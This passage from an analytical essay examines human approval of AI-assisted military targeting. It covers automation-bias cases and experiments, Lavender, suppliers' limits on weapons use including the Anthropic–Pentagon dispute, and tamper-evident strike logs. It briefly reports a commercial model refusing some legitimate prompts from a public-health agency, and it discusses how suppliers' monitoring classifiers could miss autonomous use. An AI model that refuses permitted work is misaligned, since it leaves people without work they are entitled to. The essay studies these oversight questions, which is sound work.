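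The overall refusal rate is not enough to work out the ratio. Reviewer B refuses 12.5% of the list. Someone who refused a target whenever an eight-sided die landed on 1 would refuse about as many, and still only 90% of the approved targets would be correct. An outsider therefore needs the refusal rate for wrong targets, and to calculate it somebody has to find out which targets were wrong.

The accuracy of approved targets can also mislead. If better software cut the share of wrong proposals to 1%, about 99% of the targets that Reviewer A approved would be correct. A ministry could advertise that figure even though A had contributed almost nothing to it. Errors also grow with the number of proposals. If a faster system proposed 5,000 targets at the original error rate, the careful Reviewer B would approve 100 wrong ones, more than Reviewer A approved from the first thousand.

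Reviewer B's care also leads B to reject 45 correct targets, while A rejects only 18. Rejecting that many may be too dangerous for a crew under missile attack. The example also leaves out proportionality, which an attack on a correctly identified target can still violate.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both of its crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, and they say an established habit of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to it.

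In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British board of inquiry. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the board found its criteria for doing so too broad. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply identifying the aircraft as friendly. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, not to spot false alarms, and they lacked the communications equipment that would have shown them more of the airspace.

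In the F/A-18 case, the battery was in a different mode, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). It was set to fire automatically, with its launchers on standby. When the crew readied the launchers against what looked like a ballistic missile, the system fired without a separate human decision to shoot.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Relying on the software this way would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and only nine engagements of ballistic missiles. If the software had misidentified one sortie in 5,000 as a missile (an invented rate), it would have produced about eight false alarms, nearly as many as the real engagements. The board called for more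 operator involvement and control.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had the formal authority to refuse to fire. But they had only a minute to decide, their screen wrongly labelled the aircraft a missile, and they had no second source to check the label against. They believed the missile was coming for them. Their decision to fire therefore added little to the software's classification.

An operator can also be wrong to overrule the software. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. An operator who often overrules the software is useful only if the software is usually wrong when they do so.

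### Lavender

According to the NZ Herald, Lavender is an Israeli machine-learning tool that gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. It is a decision-support system, so the case tests human approval, not autonomous weapons.

The main allegations come from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) reports that early in the Gaza war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer described being a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man. The system had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army reportedly approved this use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found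 about 90% of them correct.

If this account is accurate, the check could catch a woman on a list of supposed fighters, but not a civilian man whose data happened to resemble a militant's. Such a review, much like Reviewer A's, would leave the list about as accurate as it was before. The 10% error rate has since been widely repeated. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites the Utrecht University professor Jessica Dorsey for the claim that only around 90% of targets were legitimate. This claim probably rests on the same reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

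The Israeli military disputed the account in 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, likewise cites standing multi-step procedures for confirming that a target is military and minimising collateral damage. The NZ Herald reports that recommendations had to pass an analyst's vetting before a senior officer added them to the target bank.

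The argument resumed in September 2026 with the film *NAZA*, named after a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. The film draws on testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The Israeli military denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of strikes, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* adds that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. The military also acknowledged to the newspaper that people make more mistakes when they have less time, as in a chaotic hostage rescue in June 2024.

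The diverted missiles are the most relevant part of this defence because they suggest that people could and did stop attacks. But an outsider can't calculate how often that happened without knowing how many attacks people stopped, and out of how many. The rest of the defence consists of procedures and job titles. The anonymous officers don't give a detection rate either, and one officer's 20 seconds may not have been typical.

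Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on later reporting in The Washington Post, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. The decisive human judgement would then be the choice of a cut-off score. If a commander lowers the score at which a name goes on the list, more civilians will appear on it, and later reviewers will have more mistakes to catch. Outsiders who are promised that someone approves every strike still don't know where the commander set the cut-off.

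The military's stated goal for Habsora, the related system that proposes sites to bomb, sounds stricter. According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the military wants a "complete match" between the software's recommendation and a human analyst's. A match would be strong evidence if the analyst had worked through the intelligence without seeing the software's answer. But if the analyst saw the answer first, rubber-stamping would also produce a complete match.

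Even careful approval of each strike does not show how many people are dying overall. The Israeli military said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than 400 a day, though by no means all of them came from Lavender. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion piece in +972, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that at this volume a signature on each strike shows very little about who is dying or on what scale.

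In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026) argues that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armies have often held back simply because they could not find enough targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human team might identify a hundred targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty a day. Every approval could then be correct and lawful while total destruction rose enormously. Shereshevsky offers this as theory and leaves open whether armies without such software would destroy less.

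### Experiments on automation bias

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to accept it. Researchers have found both, depending on the participants and the task.

In an early large study, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds in which some features were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst who was either well tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

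Participants changed their answers 23% of the time, and more often in the harder rounds. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most easily swayed by an algorithm's advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most.

Switching is not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. It is also reasonable for people who can't tell the aircraft apart to take advice, and in practice the participants got an average of 2.65 pictures out of five right, hardly better than guessing.

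In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed bad advice. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These estimates are closer to what an outsider would want to know about a reviewer.

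The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is harder to interpret. The table lists 516 trials for the cadets, about as many as there would be if it included every easier round with AI advice. In some of these rounds, the advice may have agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping that answer wouldn't mean rejecting the advice. The researchers also note that people may have stuck to their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

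A study of serving soldiers supports the same conclusion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from an intelligence officer rather than from software. More detailed information removed the difference.

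This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But the study Shereshevsky describes compares sources of advice. A soldier who approves fewer of the software's proposals is not necessarily better at picking out the wrong ones, as the example of the reviewer with the die shows. Participants in a study may also be more careful than tired officers with hundreds of targets to clear. Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations.

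Other experiments found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people in a simulation to tell enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to kill each target. When a robot disagreed at random, participants reversed their decisions in most cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a medical experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Experience did not fully protect the radiologists from following wrong suggestions. With those suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

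The design of the tests may explain part of the difference. The cadets had to answer before they saw any advice, whereas an operator with a real targeting system usually sees the proposal first. The radiologists had just watched the system get ten cases right in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people make more such errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for targeting, human approval will become less informative as the software improves, because operators will have less reason to expect the remaining mistakes.

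None of these studies measured how many wrong targets operators catch in a war, but they make it unsafe to assume a high or low catch rate for any particular system.

### Human oversight as policy, and the person who takes the blame

The problem extends beyond weapons. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input.

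Green found two flaws in these policies. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because having a human overseer reassures people. Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case.

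Applied to targeting, Green's proposal would require a ministry to show that its operators catch wrong targets before it could count their approval as a safeguard. Küsters and Conradie reach a similar view of the United States and Israel. They write that both countries formally let operators veto each AI-generated target, but that the surrounding incentives and pressures make real control improbable. Their account of Israel relies heavily on disputed reporting, so it is less well supported than Green's survey.

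An approver who can't catch mistakes may still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who barely controlled a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its builders. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, early attention went to the operators' errors, although the machines had given them confusing information.

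In the fishing-boat case, the operator at the ground station would be the obvious person to blame because their name is on the approval. The engineers who set the matching threshold and the commander who allowed ten seconds for each decision are less visible. Whether a court could convict the operator is a separate question. But blame doesn't have to stop with the operator. In the Tornado inquiry, the British board looked beyond the crew to the classification criteria, the training and the missing equipment. It could do so because it investigated how the system worked as well as who had fired.

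Elish's idea has limits, because some operators are careless, and an organisation that excused every operator would give them little reason to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias as mainly a problem of human factors and training. But they also note that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault, not the individual operator.

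### Can approval be made to work?

Defenders of human approval can accept most of this and reply that armed forces should improve operators' working conditions by training them, redesigning the screens and slowing the pace.

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. The West Point cadets gave in to bad advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age and education, and they paid more attention to reliability. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or machine, was well tested, against 4.6% when it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. However, West Point selects its students, and these cadets knew more about AI before the experiment. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove the training made the difference.

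Simple warnings seem to be a weak form of training. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of cells with help from a system that was wrong about one type of image. Participants who had been warned about possible AI errors misclassified 32% of those images, compared with 35% for those who had not been warned and 4% for those working without AI. The warning helped more in the next phase, when participants no longer had the system's advice and the error rate was 15% with a warning and 24% without. The first result is the relevant one for an operator who has the software's proposal on the screen.

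Interface design has more direct military evidence behind it. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations of the software's recommendations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Less aversion means more approvals, which are an improvement only if the extra targets are correct. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs which make users verify the output independently, and warns that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. Asking an analyst for a judgement before revealing the software's answer would fit that advice, and would also make the "complete match" at Habsora a sign of independent agreement.

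The design has to suit teams as well as individuals. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA flight-deck experiments in which crews with electronic checklists followed wrong automated cues more often than crews with paper ones. They also talked less with each other before acting. If two people approve a strike, their approvals may therefore not be two independent checks.

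The case for slowing down rests partly on common sense and on the Israeli military's admission about hurried operations. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter times with more obscured pictures, so the effect of time alone is unclear. More time also doesn't cure exhaustion. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that automatic cues did not improve detection when people were alert, and that tired people became more confident in their false alarms. An officer approving a strike on a house can usually take more time, but a ship's crew facing an incoming missile can't.

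These measures could make a reviewer like A more like B. To check whether they had, an armed force could mix targets it knows are wrong into exercises on the real system, at the real pace, and count how many the operators refuse. Airports test their staff in a similar way by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Commanders would have reason to keep the results from an enemy, but they could show them to inspectors with a security clearance. The results would apply only to the system and pace tested, so the force would have to repeat the test if a commander later doubled the number of proposals per hour.

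## Promises made by AI suppliers

Private companies train many of the models behind military software, and some of these companies have promised that armed forces won't use their models in autonomous weapons. A company can back such a promise by publishing a pledge, writing a limit into its contract with the armed force, or restricting the technology itself. For example, it might keep the model on servers it controls, train the model to refuse certain requests, or let its staff see how the customer uses it.

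The public has to take someone's word that a pledge or contract term is being kept. A technical restriction can serve as evidence, but only if someone who distrusts the company can examine it.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis program. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published its AI principles. According to Fortune (2024), the principles promised that Google would not pursue weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them. They did not rule out all military work.

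The words "principal purpose" left Google a lot of room for interpretation. A general-purpose model can summarise reports, translate messages and rank targets. Google could have sold one to an army for all of these tasks and still argued that injuring people was not its principal purpose.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge from its principles, which it could do without the agreement of any customer, regulator or court. That July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Google is also one of seven companies supplying technology for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*.

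While the pledge was in force, outsiders could detect a breach only if they learned what Google was selling and to whom. Employees had the best chance of finding out, as they had with Maven. The pledge gave nobody a contract to enforce, so a breach would probably have brought only protests and bad publicity. Google removed the pledge five months before the Pentagon contract, and anyone could see the change because the company had published the pledge.

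### Anthropic's contract

Anthropic makes the Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

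The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's restriction on the department's use of Claude as a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department used the model. The military version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the scoring software can't block anything.

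Anthropic could therefore have learned of a breach only from the department, a contractor or a leak. According to Biddle, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether American forces had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he did not know.

The dispute over these terms began in the autumn of 2025, while Anthropic and the Defense Department were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

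Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems, if it did not accept the new term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and compelled it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

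Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but argued that some uses were beyond what current technology could "safely and reliably do".

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed a formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, emailed to say "we are very close here" on contract wording. The department nevertheless told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

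Michael had given his reasons for the designation in a four-page memo. He objected that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, had become increasingly hostile in the press, and could alter or disable its model during a war. He also accused Anthropic of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that account is right, a commander might have needed a company's permission during an operation. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

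The memo also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the department acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in that case, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.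 Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, but agreed that the department could choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under a broader 2018 law on procurement security. On 8 April it refused to suspend the department's decision while the case went on. The court weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

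On 25 September the court upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

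The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two results are compatible. The courts disagree more sharply about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Neither court based its ruling on whether Claude was fit to control a weapon.

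On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials supported a rehearing and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of early December, no decision on the petition appears to be public, so the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. Lin's ruling set aside only the designation under section 3252, and the government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

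The department spent months trying to remove the contract term, even though Anthropic could hardly have noticed a secret breach, which shows that the term had some value. But it could protect the public only while the department was willing to buy Claude under it.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified use of its models on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), published the next day, lists three "red lines", one of which rules out any use of the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

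The contract wording on the same page is narrower. It allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The published clause restricts OpenAI's model only where some other rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not always require it, because senior officials can authorize weapons that attack without an operator's approval. If they did, OpenAI would have difficulty showing from the clause that its model was barred from directing the weapon. The clause mostly repeats limits that already bind the department, whereas the red line applies whether or not another rule requires human control.

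OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. That could matter because Trump has ordered an update of the directive. The published text gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing but not in the clause about human control. Even if the contract freezes the 2023 policy, officials could still approve autonomous weapons.

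OpenAI published additional wording on 2 March, after critics attacked the deal and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The published additions do not change the clause on weapons.

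OpenAI's stronger argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, whereas its models run only in the cloud (in data centres), not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. The company also runs a "safety stack" that includes classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work on the project. OpenAI claims that these measures let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

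Running the model in the cloud instead of on the weapon makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but it doesn't rule out all of them. A loitering munition with no radio link can't query a data centre, and one with a jammed or slow link would be unreliable. But a munition with a working link could send sensor data to the cloud and receive a target in return. If no person intervened, the munition and the distant model would together form an autonomous weapon system.

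A classifier also has access to only part of the system. Suppose the software behind the coastal munition uses a model to identify which of two radio signals comes from an air-defence radar. The request and the answer could be identical whether an officer reads the answer or another program passes it straight to the munition. To know whether a person made the decision, OpenAI would need information about the rest of the system, perhaps from its cleared staff.

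Technical limits can also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An armed force would reasonably worry about a similar refusal during an operation.

OpenAI criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies, and the district court's findings about Anthropic support that criticism. Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo. OpenAI's approach also carries a legal risk. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because a supplier could use its control over future versions to deny a product's function. A company that can update classifiers while the military uses its model has more direct control than Anthropic had. The same reasoning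 might apply to that company if it used its control against the department's wishes.

### What an outsider could confirm

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contract. The Intercept obtained more of it through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, which produced more than 400 pages of documents from the four suppliers. Biddle reports that the version dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it, so the public cannot see what the section requires.

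The same lawsuit produced a document in which the department sought OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase in a draft, and the department said no active contract with OpenAI contains it. Neither supplied the full final text. The Intercept had asked for only final contracts but could not establish which document was final. It is suing OpenAI over copyright, but this difficulty does not depend on trusting either side.

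| Kind of limit | Who can change it | Who can detect a breach | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge (Google) | The company alone | Employees, or outsiders who learn of the work | Protests and bad publicity |
| Contract term (Anthropic) | Both parties by agreement | The department and its contractors; the supplier only if someone tells it | The supplier can end the contract or go to court |
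| Technical restriction (OpenAI) | The company, by its own account | The company, as far as its classifiers and staff can see | Software may block the request, and the company can end the contract |

None of these arrangements gives an outside body a published right to inspect the system. An inspector with a security clearance could check some of OpenAI's claims, for example by testing the classifiers with prohibited requests or examining which networks can reach the model. Without such an inspection, the public has to rely on OpenAI's word that its technical restrictions work.

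### Who should decide?

The government's argument is about democratic authority. In the post announcing the measures, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations, and said "unelected tech executives" should not determine the future of the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes the point more calmly. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that the company may become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

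People who distrust military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in war that are ultimately state obligations, including decisions about guardrails and targeting recommendations. A company with the power to set limits could set bad ones, and voters can't remove its directors.

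A supplier that refuses to sell its product for one purpose can do little to prevent that use if the customer can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said it had many to choose from. But changing suppliers takes time. On 11 September, more than six months after the first order, the department was still preparing to move its last classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A supplier that withdrew without warning during those months might have disrupted operations, so the government's concern about dependence was reasonable even though Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model.

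Allowing "all lawful uses" also transfers less power to voters than the phrase suggests. Unless Congress passes firmer limits, the department can rewrite its own directive, so officials decide many of the questions that a supplier's contract would otherwise settle.

The suppliers' main argument about weapons is technical. In a statement that Built In quotes, Anthropic wrote that today's leading models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and that such use would endanger both soldiers and civilians. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the department's military expertise. Because this argument depends on the models' current reliability, the limit could end when they improve.

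Anthropic also made a moral argument, telling the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The government's objection to unelected executives is stronger against this argument, because a supplier has special knowledge of its model's failures but no more authority than anyone else over the country's values.

Both sides have based arguments on the unpredictability of AI models. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges treated this as a reason for the department to distrust the supplier. Unpredictability is at least as good a reason to keep such a model from selecting targets on its own, and it applies to Anthropic's competitors too.

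Tests could settle much of the disagreement about reliability. The department and outside cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before approving it for use. Yet neither Amodei's refusal nor Hegseth's reply included an error rate for any targeting task. Outsiders had to rely on either Anthropic's claim that its model was not ready or the department's promise to use it responsibly.

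### Making the model replaceable

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design that would make this conflict matter less. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of what model outputs may influence, how the system routes tasks, which model version it runs, what limits apply, what it records, and who approves the final action. A state can lose this control even with a human in the loop if a supplier determines which options that person sees.

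They describe several ways this could happen without bad intent. A supplier might build refusals into the model, change its behaviour in an update, or threaten to withdraw it. The state might also be unable to find out why the model suppressed an answer. They propose treating the supplier's model as a replaceable part inside a system that the state owns.

1. State software receives the radio signals and records where each came from and how reliable the source is.
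2. One or more suppliers' models assess the signals. They produce an assessment in a standard format, not a command to attack.
3. State software checks the models' confidence and sends doubtful cases to another model or a person.
4. The state's own rules determine whether the assessment can go further. A rule might require a camera image near a fishing port.
5. An authorised officer approves or refuses the attack.
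6. A log records the model and version, the prompts, the rules that applied, what people did and what happened.

If a supplier withdrew, the state could use another model in the second step and keep its rules, logs and officers. The rest of the system would need little change because every model's reports would use the same format. Wei and Shu propose that procurement officials ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

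The design does not allow a model's output to trigger an attack directly. A state that adopted it in full would therefore impose on itself a limit much like the one Anthropic wanted, and elected authorities would decide whether to keep or repeal it.

Wei and Shu offer a conceptual argument with no experiments, and they withhold the internal methods of their own system as trade secrets. Replacing a model is also harder than it looks in the diagram. Two models that use the same format can make different errors, so one might recognise a fishing boat's radar that the other mistakes for a military one. The state would have to repeat its tests after each change. The state's own rules also cannot remove refusals that a supplier has trained into a model, although they can send the task to a different model.

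The log would help an investigator more than any of the suppliers' promises, because it would link a particular strike to a model version and an officer's decision. But the design gives the log to the state, so if the munition sank a fishing boat, the armed force under investigation could hold the only record of why the boat was hit.

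## Logs, tests and built-in limits that outsiders can check

If an armed force holds the only log of a strike, it can edit the log, and even an honest force would struggle to prove that it had not. Cryptographers worked out most of a remedy decades ago. The force keeps the log secret but gives an outside body a short code calculated from it. If anyone later edits the log, it will no longer match the code.

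A log covers one strike. To judge whether the weapon was fit for use, an outsider needs other evidence, such as trial results, built-in limits, and proof of which software it was running.

### What a strike record should contain

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed a record to prove that a person had ordered an attack. It would hold the video and other data the operator saw, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands the console received. It would also identify the operator and the commander, perhaps through physical keys that each must carry and that the weapon needs to work.

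An investigator of the fishing-boat strike would also want to know how the software mistook the boat for an air-defence radar. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a design for automated defence of computer networks, lists the items that would help: the input data, the versions of the model and its rules, confidence scores, the actions the software considered, the commands it carried out, and any human override. A full record adapted to the coastal munition might look like this.

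| Item | In the fishing-boat case |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | The raw radio signal, so that engineers can run the match again |
| Software version | The program and trained model that made the match |
| Settings | The area, hours, target profile and matching threshold |
| System output | "Air-defence radar, 94% match", and the other radar that the software ranked lower |
| What the operator saw | A map symbol, with or without a camera picture |
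| Response time | Four seconds between the proposal and the approval |
| Authorisation | The operator who approved and the commander in charge |

The raw signal takes up the most storage and is probably the most useful item. Without it, investigators have the software's conclusion but can't test whether a different threshold would have prevented the attack on the boat.

It also matters when log entries are written. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that software should create each entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end. If a unit fills in the record after learning that it sank a fishing boat, its members have a reason to say they looked at the screen for longer than they did.

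### Building a tamper-evident log

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code. The same record always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the code to the record. To protect a whole log, the software links the codes in a chain:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

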